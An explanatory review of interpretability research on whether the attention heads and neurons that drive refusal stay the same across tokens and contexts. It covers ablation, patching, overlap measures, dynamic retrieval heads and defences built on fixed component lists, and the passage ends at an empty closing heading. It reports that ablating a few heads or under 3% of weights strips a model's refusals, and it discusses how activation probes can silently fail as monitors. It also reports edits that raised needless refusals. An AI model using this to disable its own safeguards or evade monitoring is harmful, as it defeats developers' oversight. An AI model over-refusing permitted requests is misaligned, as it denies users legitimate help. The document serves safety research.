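# Do the Safety-Relevant Parts of a Language Model Stay the Same Across Contexts and Tokens?

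## How researchers locate the parts of a model that matter for safety

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. The training adjusts billions of numerical weights at once, and nobody decides in advance which of them will produce the new behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, try to identify the parts responsible afterwards. They have reported individual parts that seem to be largely responsible for recognising a harmful request or producing a refusal, and engineers have started to build defences on those parts. Researchers usually find them by pooling evidence from many prompts. This doesn't establish whether the same parts are still responsible at a particular word in a particular conversation, and researchers disagree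 about whether they are.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that operates on tokens (words or fragments of words). Given a sequence of tokens, a transformer computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 passes through the network, all with the same weights.

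Within a pass, every token position starts out as a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The network then sends these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole architecture in terms of it:

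stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for that token's position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, transforms the result and adds it to the stream. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

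A component here is any part of a model that a researcher can single out and alter, such as an attention head, a neuron, a whole layer or a set of weights. Even Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that is small by current standards, has 1,024 attention heads and far more neurons.

Directions and circuits both spread over several components. A direction is a line in the space of activations, the numbers that the network computes during a pass. Researchers call a line a refusal direction if the model's activations lie further along it on requests the model refuses than on requests it answers. A circuit is a subset of components, together with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) add in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that what counts as the circuit depends on how the researcher draws the network's graph, selects the connections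 and measures success.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies "harmful detection heads" by their attention to harmful content in the request. It identifies "refusal heads" and "safety neurons" by how strongly their outputs point along a refusal direction while the model is answering.

### Scoring one component

Attribution scores each component by how much it contributes to some output. It needs a number that tracks the behaviour being studied. For refusal, a simple choice would be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the first token of the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer such logit differences to probabilities, partly because components add to logits roughly linearly, whereas the same change in logits can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

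Because a model's components add their outputs together, multiplying an attention head's output by the final matrix gives that head's direct contribution to each logit. This calculation leaves out the head's indirect effect through later layers, whose input it changes.

Researchers measure a component's total effect by ablation. They run the model on a prompt and record the score, then run it again with that component's output replaced, and take the difference. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push a network into states it never normally reaches, in which case a lower score may reflect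 general damage, and that the choice of ablation can change which components seem to matter.

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda explain activation patching with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and inserts one saved activation at the same place in the network. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a building's location, so the parts that handle grammar behave alike in both and the comparison excludes them. To study refusal, the researcher would pair a harmful request with a harmless one worded as similarly as possible.

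What a patch tests depends on its direction. Inserting an activation from the harmless run into the harmful run, called noising, tests whether the component was necessary for the refusal. Inserting an activation from the harmful run into the harmless run, called denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to cause a refusal. The two tests can disagree when components interact. If a later component responds only when A and B are both active, breaking A alone destroys the behaviour, but restoring A alone does nothing. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but breaking A alone does nothing, so a researcher who breaks components one at a time will miss both. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves more generally that patching single sites cannot detect some interactions between sites.

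Exact patching is also slow, because it takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B and 500 prompts, that makes 512,000 runs. Attribution patching is the cheap substitute. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, write the exact effect of component *i* as

Δᵢ = F(vᵢ) − F(0)

where F(0) is the score in the ordinary run and F(vᵢ) is the score when component *i* alone takes its value from the other prompt. The approximation replaces Δᵢ with the slope of F at the starting point, meaning the rate at which the score begins to change as component *i* moves towards its other value. A single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, yields the slopes for all components at once.

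The slope equals the effect only if the score keeps changing at that rate over the whole change, and often it does not. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause the method to miss components with real effects. In an example on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the error and that a component's error tended to recur from one prompt to the next. Adding prompts does not correct a recurring error, so a gradient-based ranking can leave out the same head however large the dataset is.

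### From many scores to one list

Each of these methods can score one component on one prompt at one token. To identify a model's "safety heads", researchers usually average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring components, which form the static set. The active set is the group of components that perform the measured function at one token of one input.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, drew this contrast for heads that copy information out of a long document. They count a head as active at a given token if the position it attends to most is inside the relevant passage and holds the token the model produces next. This rule gives a yes or no at each step, so researchers can list the active heads for each token and compare them with the 20 heads that score highest on average. Refusal has no similarly simple rule, because a model can decline in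 many wordings and a head may contribute to the refusal without copying anything.

Averaging scores across prompts is useful because the score from a single prompt may reflect an accident of phrasing. But averaging also filters out parts that matter on only a few prompts, even if they matter a lot on those prompts.

Averaging ablation effects across tokens can miss a head that determines whether a model refuses at some of them. Suppose a researcher measures these effects at 100 tokens where a model is declining a request. Twenty heads each contribute 0.5 to the refusal score at every token, while head A contributes 4.0 at ten tokens and nothing at the other 90. Head A's average is 0.4, so a top-20 list would leave it out. If refusal scores 3 points above the alternative at those ten tokens, removing any one of the twenty steady heads reduces the margin to 2.5 and the model still refuses,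 but removing A puts refusal 1 point below the alternative. Averaging also hides a head that adds 2 at half the tokens and subtracts 2 at the rest, because its mean is zero.

Published rankings contain milder cases. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by their importance for safety behaviour in general and then for prompts about suicide. The top neuron for the suicide prompts ranked 11th in general, and the top neuron in general was not among the top 500 for the suicide prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of a related weakness in circuits, which can approximate a model's average performance on a dataset well but its performance on individual examples poorly.

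This bears on a common argument that only a few parts of a model matter for safety. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) scored heads on harmful queries and found that most scored near zero while a handful scored far higher. It concludes that a model has few safety heads. The scores are decent evidence that few heads matter often, but weaker evidence of how many matter at some point, because a head like A, which matters only rarely, gets a low score.

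### Four meanings of staying the same

The weights of a released model do not change while it generates text. An attention head, such as head 7 of layer 14, is present at every token, but whether it contributes to the behaviour being studied can vary. "Stable" has at least four meanings when applied to safety-relevant parts, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The attention heads that cause a model to refuse at the first word of its answer may or may not be the ones that keep it refusing at the fortieth word, or ten turns later when the user returns to the subject.

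A model may use the same components or different ones for a question about explosives and a question about self-harm, or for a plain request and a disguised version of it. The components can vary even within a narrow task. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits one prompt at a time for a simple grammatical task, working out which of two named people receives an object, and found that the circuits fell into distinct clusters.

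**Across identification datasets.** Researchers can repeat the search with a different set of prompts and check whether it produces the same list. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, call this property convergent identifiability and argue that a real safety region should have it. Failing the test counts against a list, but passing it doesn't show that the region is fixed, because two datasets with a similar mix of prompts can produce the same top 20 heads even if the active heads change at every token.

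The parts of a model that matter for safety may move when a developer trains the model further, or be in different places in a second model trained from a new random start. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained many copies of small GPT-style models that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched each attention head to the most similar one in the other copies by comparing attention patterns on the same prompts. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream varied less than the heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in different models, but in different places. A list of head numbers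 is therefore specific to one trained model.

For a model already in use, it matters most whether the safety-relevant parts stay the same across tokens and inputs. The model's weights and any list of those parts compiled by its developer are fixed, but the text it processes keeps changing.

### Measuring overlap

To compare two sets of components, most of this literature divides the number of members they share by the number of distinct members in both together:

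overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union (IoU), measures how much two sets overlap. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) lists heads that its procedure selected under different random seeds. One seed gave eight heads, written here as (layer, number): (10,2), (14,7), (15,10), (16,1), (16,14), (17,3), (19,6) and (19,14). A second seed gave seven heads, with (12,14) added and (16,1) and (16,14) missing. The two sets share six of the nine different heads they contain, so the overlap score is 6/9, or 0.67.

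The overlap score is lower than the share of members two sets have in common, which can mislead a casual reader. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a defence against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that selects a fifth of a model's heads. Across repeated training runs, the mean overlap score was 0.583, which corresponds to 73.6% of the heads in common. Two random selections of the same size would score about 0.11.

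The overlap score also depends on the sizes of the sets. A static set of 20 heads that includes all six active heads scores only 6/20, or 0.30. Some papers compare many sets at once. Li and colleagues count a component as shared only if it appears in every set, which is a stricter test than averaging over pairs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* also reports a third seed; the three pairwise scores average 0.69, while the score for all three sets at once is 5/9, or 0.56. The gap can be much wider with ten sets.

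A low overlap score means that the sets being compared share few heads. Different heads may still perform the same function, which biologists call degeneracy, and the score cannot detect this.

### What rests on the list

Several kinds of safety work identify a set of safety-relevant parts once and then treat that set as fixed. One proposal is to freeze the safety-critical weights while a customer fine-tunes the model for another purpose, so that the customer's training cannot weaken its refusals. Li and colleagues describe this as a central motive for locating those weights. Other methods adjust the model's attention heads. ASGuard, one of the earlier defences that Obidov and colleagues compare with their own, finds heads that jailbreaks exploit and multiplies the output of each by a fixed set of factors. AttentionSwitch also keeps the same selected heads, but it recomputes the strength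 of the adjustment at each token of the prompt. It makes no further adjustment while the model generates its answer. Anyone who has a model's weights can also use this knowledge to remove its refusals, by ablating the parts that support them.

If a real model has a head like head A in the invented example, a developer who freezes the top 20 heads leaves it unprotected. Fine-tuning could erase its contribution, and the model would then comply at the tokens where A had been decisive. An evaluation that averages over all 100 tokens would show only a drop of 0.4 from a total of more than 10.

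Many monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a property such as harmful intent from a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues list real-time monitoring among the goals of interpretability, but they caution that a probe can succeed by detecting activations that correlate with the property and play no part in what the model does. A developer who fits a probe on short prompts and then runs it on long conversations assumes that the same activations still indicate the property. If they don't, the probe still returns a score, and the developer can't tell from a low score whether the conversation is harmless or different activations now represent the property.

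## The view that safety behaviour rests on a few fixed parts

Some researchers argue that refusal depends on only a few parts of a model, and on the same few nearly every time. If so, a developer could safely rely on a list of those parts. The evidence comes from experiments that disable small pieces of a model. Most pieces have little effect on refusal when disabled, but a few have a very large effect, and those few tend to be the same across different collections of harmful requests. If training had spread refusal evenly through the model, disabling any one small piece would have little effect. The view would also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, since a small set of weights is easy to disturb by accident.

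Some researchers consider it a defect that safety behaviour depends on a few attention heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) proposes randomly switching off heads during safety training so that the model learns to refuse without relying on any particular few.

### Separating safety weights from ordinary ones

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the safety-relevant weights of Llama-2-chat, an open model family from Meta. They borrowed two scores from pruning, the practice of shrinking a model by deleting weights it can do without. Both scores use examples of the model declining a harmful instruction. For a single weight *w*:

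SNIP(*w*) = average over examples of |*w* × slope of the loss with respect to *w*|

Wanda(*w*) = |*w*| × size of the input that *w* multiplies

SNIP estimates how much setting *w* to zero would change the loss, which is low when the model gives its refusal a high probability. It uses the same kind of slope approximation as attribution patching and can go wrong in the same way. Wanda estimates how much setting *w* to zero would change the layer's immediate output, whether or not that affects the refusal.

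The weights that scored highest on refusals turned out to be weights the model needs for nearly everything. When Wei and colleagues zeroed them, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary language tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Declining a request takes comprehension and grammar as well as caution. They therefore scored every weight again on ordinary instructions and subtracted one list from the other:

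safety-critical weights = top weights on refusals − top weights on ordinary instructions

Removing less than 3% of the model's weights made it comply with almost every harmful test instruction, while its accuracy on ordinary tests stayed above 0.5.

Three per cent of a model with 7 billion weights is about 200 million weights, so the set is small only relative to the whole model. The subtraction is also designed to remove weights that rank highly for both refusal and ordinary language. The remaining weights serve refusal and little else, so they don't include everything refusal depends on.

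The same experiments showed that probes can find information about harmfulness in parts of the model that have little to do with refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on each attention head's activations, and for more than half of the heads it distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the best classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the subtracted weights did, for the same loss of ordinary accuracy.

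### Ships and Sahara

Zhou and colleagues, in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, narrowed the search to attention heads. Their Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, starts from a harmful request and the model's probabilities for the very next token, which is the first token of its answer. They disable one head, run the request again and measure how far the probabilities have moved:

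Ships(request, head) = Σ P(t) × log [P(t) / P′(t)]

Here P(t) is the intact model's probability for token *t*, P′(t) is the probability with the head disabled, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The score measures any change, including harmless ones. Suppose the intact model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and disabling a head makes them equally likely. The score is 0.37. It would also be 0.37 if the second word were "Unfortunately", even though the model would then refuse either way. Zhou and colleagues accept this because aligned models word their refusals so uniformly that a change in wording is probably a move towards compliance. They checked this by generating answers of up to 128 tokens and counting those that contained no refusal phrase, after excluding very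 short or repetitive output.

One experiment disabled the highest-scoring attention head for each request. Averaged over three collections of harmful requests, the share that Llama-2-7b-chat answered rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b, which is built on the same Llama-2 base, it rose from 27% to 55%.

Those figures come from choosing a head separately for each request, so they aren't evidence that one head matters throughout. A dataset-level version of Ships comes closer, because it chooses a single head for a whole collection of harmful requests. It gathers the model's top-layer activations for all the requests, extracts the few patterns that account for most of the variation among them, and measures how far those patterns rotate when a head is disabled. Disabling the head chosen this way raised the share of requests that Llama-2-7b-chat answered by 0.63 on one collection and 0.58 on another,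 compared with 0.66 and 0.62 when the head was chosen separately for each request.

So allowing a different head for each request gained almost nothing, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for the fixed-parts view. It isn't decisive, because the per-request choice relied on the first-token score and may not have found the most important head for every request. Even so, when Zhou and colleagues disabled each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn, the same few mattered in both collections.

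They also found that Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b share many top-scoring heads. When they replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of the base model, which had received no safety training, the combined model refused nearly as well as before. This suggests that the heads' role comes largely from the original training on text, and that safety training built on heads that already existed.

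Zhou and colleagues wrote a search procedure called Sahara to find groups of heads. It starts with an empty group. In each round, it tests every remaining head by disabling it together with the heads already in the group, then adds the one that produces the largest dataset-level shift. It usually runs for no more than five rounds. Because the heads chosen earlier are already disabled when it tests later candidates, Sahara can find a head that matters only once another is gone. Like other one-at-a-time tests, it will usually miss two heads if each can fully compensate for the loss of the other.

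The effect was largest with three heads, which make up about 0.018% of the model's parameters, but it was only about 0.1 higher than with one head. *SafeSeek* (2026) cites Sahara as showing that safety is often concentrated in a sparse subset of heads.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers disabled a head. The Llama-2 figures above come from flattening the head's attention so that it gives equal weight to every token so far. When they instead shrank a head's output almost to zero, disabling the top head chosen for a whole collection changed the share of answered requests by only 0.01. The two methods' top-ten lists had very little in common.

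Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads matter because they pick out harmful content in the request. They suggest that shrinking a head's output can understate its importance, because other parameters may preserve its influence. But a head with flattened attention still adds a blend of information from all the earlier tokens to the residual stream, and later layers may seldom receive such a blend from that head. Some of the measured effect may come from this unusual signal rather than from losing the head's normal output.

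### Testing the selection methods

A method can return a short list of parts even if those parts don't matter. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts selected by several scoring methods actually matter. Each part was a row of weights that computes one number in the output of a layer's matrix. They disabled rows by setting them to zero, without retraining the model.

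Their general test covered Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and three models from the Llama 3 family with roughly 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They zeroed the rows that a method ranked lowest and, separately, the rows it ranked highest, and each time measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. If the method ranks rows well, perplexity should rise only a little when the lowest-ranked rows are zeroed and a lot when the highest-ranked rows are.

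Two of the methods were forms of attribution. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces an output score backwards through the network, and integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a zero input to the real one. At 30% of rows, attribution generally beat the simpler methods by two to four orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues report these figures, where the last column compares a method's ranking from 8 sample texts with its ranking from 128:

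| Method | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% | Rank correlation, 8 vs 128 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attribution rankings averaged | 66 | 0.945 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 0.965 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 | 0.913 |
| Average activation | 139,874 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, adapted to rows | 360,083 | 0.9998 |

Even the best of these models is badly damaged, since the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B has a perplexity of 16.5 when intact. The last column shows that Wanda and average activation gave nearly the same ranking however many texts the researchers used. Yet both were poor guides to which parts could be removed without much damage, so a team that chose methods for their consistency would have chosen the wrong ones. This doesn't count against the 3% result of Wei and colleagues, who used SNIP for their subtraction.

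To test refusal, Eswar and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of the three Llama models and Qwen3-8B, with matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts about hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law. At the last position of each prompt, they compared the logits of tokens that open a refusal with those of tokens that open a compliant answer. They then zeroed the rows that pushed towards compliance more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, except for rows important for ordinary language.

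This edit made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmful prompts. The unedited model refused 49% of harmful prompts about hate and a smaller share in the other areas. The edited model refused between 82% and 95% of harmful prompts about hate and crime, and at most 8% of harmless prompts. Selecting rows by average activation instead reduced refusals of harmful prompts about hate to 12%.

As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer. On crime, this produced 26% refusals, compared with 93% for the selected rows, so the effect depended on which rows were zeroed and not just on their layers.

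But the edit also raised the rate of needless refusals on a harder benchmark from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits lowered accuracy in school mathematics by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medicine and law, the researchers had to zero up to a tenth of all rows, and mathematics accuracy fell to zero.

This is good evidence that a small set of rows can control whether a model refuses. It is weaker evidence that refusal is located in those rows, because the zeroed rows had been suppressing refusal. The set is also not unique. Zeroing the top 1% of rows under either of the two attribution methods made the model refuse, even though the two sets had an overlap score of only 3–6%, compared with 0.5% for a random selection.

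Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that their rows are sufficient and specific, but don't claim that they are necessary. The rows also varied by subject. In Qwen3-8B, the rows for hate and the rows for crime had an overlap score of 0.445, but neither set scored above 0.13 against the rows for medicine or law.

A strong version of the fixed-parts view also requires that no quite different list of parts works equally well. Otherwise, a developer who protects one list can't be sure that refusal depends on it.

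### Neurons with one main job

For years, neurons looked like poor candidates for any fixed list of safety-relevant parts. Many seemed polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, so a neuron selected for its role in refusal might do something different a few words later.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this reputation was mostly undeserved. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and how broadly one defines a single job.

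Other work from 2026 gives similar evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looks at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds the name John for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

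If these findings hold for safety-relevant neurons, they remove one objection to a static set, because a neuron in the set would mean much the same thing wherever it was active. But the findings don't show that the neuron is active, or needed, at every token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because its fixed vector is multiplied by an activation that changes from token to token. A neuron that only marked requests about explosives, for example, would add almost nothing to a conversation about self-harm.

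Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured how much of this activity a model can do without. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many specialised blocks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A neuron's activation falls in those ranges only about 6% of the time, so even a neuron with a clear function may be dispensable at most tokens.

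How far this generalises is in dispute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the four conventional model families tested, larger models needed more neurons at each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Whether the active set is small therefore depends on whether it is measured as a share or a count.

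Even a strongly active neuron may not be necessary. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally have a readable connection to the fact.

### Scores from the start of short conversations

Most of the safety evidence comes from the start of the answer. The single-request version of Ships uses the probabilities for the answer's first token, and the refusal test of Eswar and colleagues uses the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts that same token. Wei and colleagues scored whole refusals, but they combined the tokens into one score for each weight, so a weight that mattered only at, say, the fortieth word could rank low. They also took their search prompts and test prompts from the same dataset, AdvBench.

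The prompts in this work are mostly single short requests. Zhou and colleagues left out system prompts, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation, reasoning that these add a separate layer of protection. In a supplementary test they restored Llama-2's standard template and system prompt. Disabling the safety head then raised the share of answered requests from 0 to a little over 0.3, compared with a rise to 0.64 without the template and system prompt. A few lines of extra context may therefore change how much a model depends on its most important head, and a long conversation adds much more context.

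Zhou and colleagues started Llama-2-7b-chat's replies with an agreeable phrase and tested whether the model would later correct itself. It complied with 35% of AdvBench requests, and with 68% when they disabled the safety head, so the head contributes to late corrections as well as to immediate refusals. But they disabled it for the entire run, including while the model was processing the request. The head may have marked the request as harmful before the answer began, and that mark may have influenced later tokens, or the head may have acted again when the model corrected itself. Researchers would have to disable the head at one token at a time to distinguish these possibilities.

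## The view that the working parts change from token to token

A model has to do different things at different tokens, even in a short answer. A one-sentence refusal might open with an apology, name the thing the user asked for and then give a reason, and the model may not use the same attention heads for each step. Some researchers therefore see a static set as a list of the heads that are useful most often, which may differ a lot from the heads the model uses at a given token. If they are right, a developer who protects or monitors the top 20 heads will cover some tokens well and others badly.

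Disabling attention heads at one token at a time directly tests this view. Lin and colleagues did so for copying, which is much easier to detect inside a model than refusal, and their results are the most detailed evidence for the view.

### Heads that copy from a long document

Research on copying relies on the needle-in-a-haystack test. Researchers insert one sentence, the needle, into a long and unrelated document, then ask the model a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, ran about 600 of these tests on each model and scored every head:

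retrieval score(*h*) = needle tokens that head *h* copied / all tokens in the needle

A head counts as copying a token if, when the model generates that token, the head attends most to the same token in the needle. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over all the tests and classed any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. About 3–6% of the heads in each model qualified. Masking the top 20 in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B reduced its accuracy to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they masked 20 random heads.

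This set is static, but Wu and colleagues already saw variation within it. In the same model, 12 heads copied at least one token in every context the researchers tried. Others copied only one phrase of the needle.

Lin and colleagues dropped the averaging and applied the same rule at each step of the answer, counting a head as active if it scores 1:

S(*t*, *h*) = 1 if head *h* attends most to a needle token at step *t* and the model generates that same token; otherwise 0

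The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random identifier, so the model could neither guess the answer nor remember it from training. Lin and colleagues tested five open models:

| Model | Active heads per step (mean ± standard deviation) | Heads active at least once | Overlap with static top 20 | Overlap between adjacent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 ± 7.7 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
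| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 ± 6.2 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 ± 10.4 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 ± 5.5 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 ± 7.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 heads per step on average, but nearly a quarter of its heads copied something at some point. The set of active heads also changed quickly, with an overlap of only 0.28 between consecutive tokens.

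Some of that turnover may come from changes in the number of active heads, which are large, as the standard deviations show. Suppose five heads are active at one token, and the same five plus 15 others are active at the next. The overlap is 5/20, or 0.25, even though no head has dropped out. Scores could therefore be low even for a model that always activates its heads in the same order but activates more of them at some tokens.

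Lin and colleagues also report an entropy for each model, which measures how widely the copying is spread across heads. All five models score above ln 20, or about 3.0, which they take as the value for a fixed set of 20 heads. But they define each head's probability as the share of all steps at which it is active, and these probabilities can add up to more than 1. Under that definition, 20 fixed heads that were each active half the time would score 6.9, higher than any model in the study, so the reported entropies don't rule out a fixed set.

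### A larger pool of heads

Lin and colleagues argue that a developer could not capture the active heads just by using a longer static list, as would be possible if those heads always came from a fixed pool. When they extended the list from 20 heads to 50 and then 100, the overlap fell each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.21 to 0.12. They conclude that even the longer lists leave out most of the active heads.

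Their figures suggest the opposite. A longer list lowers the overlap score even if it includes every active head. If all 13 active heads were among the top 100, the score would be 13/100, or 0.13. The reported score is 0.1236, close to that maximum.

It is possible to estimate the number of shared heads from the published averages. Let *a* be the number of active heads, *k* the length of the static list, *x* the number of heads in both, and *J* the overlap score. Then:

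*J* = *x* / (*a* + *k* − *x*), so *x* = *J*(*a* + *k*) / (1 + *J*)

For Llama-3.1-8B and the top 100, *x* = 0.1236 × 112.97 / 1.1236 = 12.4. That is 96% of the 12.97 heads active at an average step. For the top 20 the same calculation gives 8.6 heads, or 66%. The results for all five models are similar:

| Model | Overlap with top 100 | Highest possible overlap | Estimated share of active heads in top 20 | Estimated share in top 100 |
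|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1236 | 0.1297 | 66% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0964 | 0.0969 | 73% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1799 | 0.2018 | 63% | 91% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0612 | 0.0620 | 73% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.0606 | 0.0613 | 66% | 99% |

These shares are rough because they treat averages over many steps as if they described a single step. We can set a firmer lower limit for the top 100. The two sets together always contain at least 100 heads, so they must share at least 100 × 0.1236, or 12.36, heads on average. That is 95% of the active heads, provided both averages cover the same steps. A random list of 100 heads would contain about 10% of the active heads.

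The evidence counts against short lists but not against long ones. A top-20 list misses about a third of the heads that are copying at a typical token, while a list of 100, a tenth of the model's heads, misses very few. In Llama-3.1-8B, the longer list misses roughly one head every two tokens, and the missed heads include at least 138 different ones. Some of them may be decisive at the rare tokens where they are active, but we can't tell from these averages.

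### Masking the heads in use

To find out whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice for every token of the answer. They first ran it normally to identify the active heads, and discarded the token it produced. Then they masked those heads, ran the model again, and kept the new token. For comparison, they masked as many heads as the main experiment had masked on average, chosen either from the top of the static list or at random.

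Masking the active heads made Llama-3.1-8B fail at almost every combination of document length and needle position, while masking static or random heads made it fail at only some. Lin and colleagues conclude that the active heads are irreplaceable.

The comparison favors that result because the rule for choosing active heads uses information about the token the model is about to produce. By definition, the main experiment masks every head attending to the right place at that moment. The static list is compiled in advance, and by the estimate above, its top 20 omits more than four of the 13 heads active at an average step, so masking static heads leaves some of the copying heads in place. The two experiments also mask the same number of heads only on average. At a token with 25 active heads, the main experiment masks all 25 and the comparison masks about 13.

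The scoring makes the gap look larger because an answer counts as correct only if the whole identifier is right. If the identifier were 20 tokens long and masking left a 90% chance of getting each one right, the model would produce the full string only about 12% of the time. Lin and colleagues also report a measure that gives partial credit.

The experiment shows that a model can't copy once it has lost all the heads that are copying. This is useful to know because the heads might have been attending to the needle without contributing anything. But it doesn't show that active heads outside the static list do work that heads on the list could not do. To test that, researchers could mask equal numbers of active heads from inside and outside the top 20.

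Lin and colleagues come closer to this in an experiment that masks the active heads a few at a time. They looked for heads that began copying only after others were masked, as would happen if the model could repair itself, and counted how many of these were in the static top 20. Once they had masked five or more heads, the count was between 4.5 and 7. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20. They interpret this as evidence that static heads start copying when the active heads are masked but can't make up for their loss.

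The count is the highest at any single token of each answer, so it is a poor guide to the count at a typical token. Another problem is that the rule selects heads that attend to whatever needle token the model generates. If masking makes the model generate the wrong part of the identifier, a head attending to that part may count as a replacement even though it contributed to the error.

### Predicting the active heads

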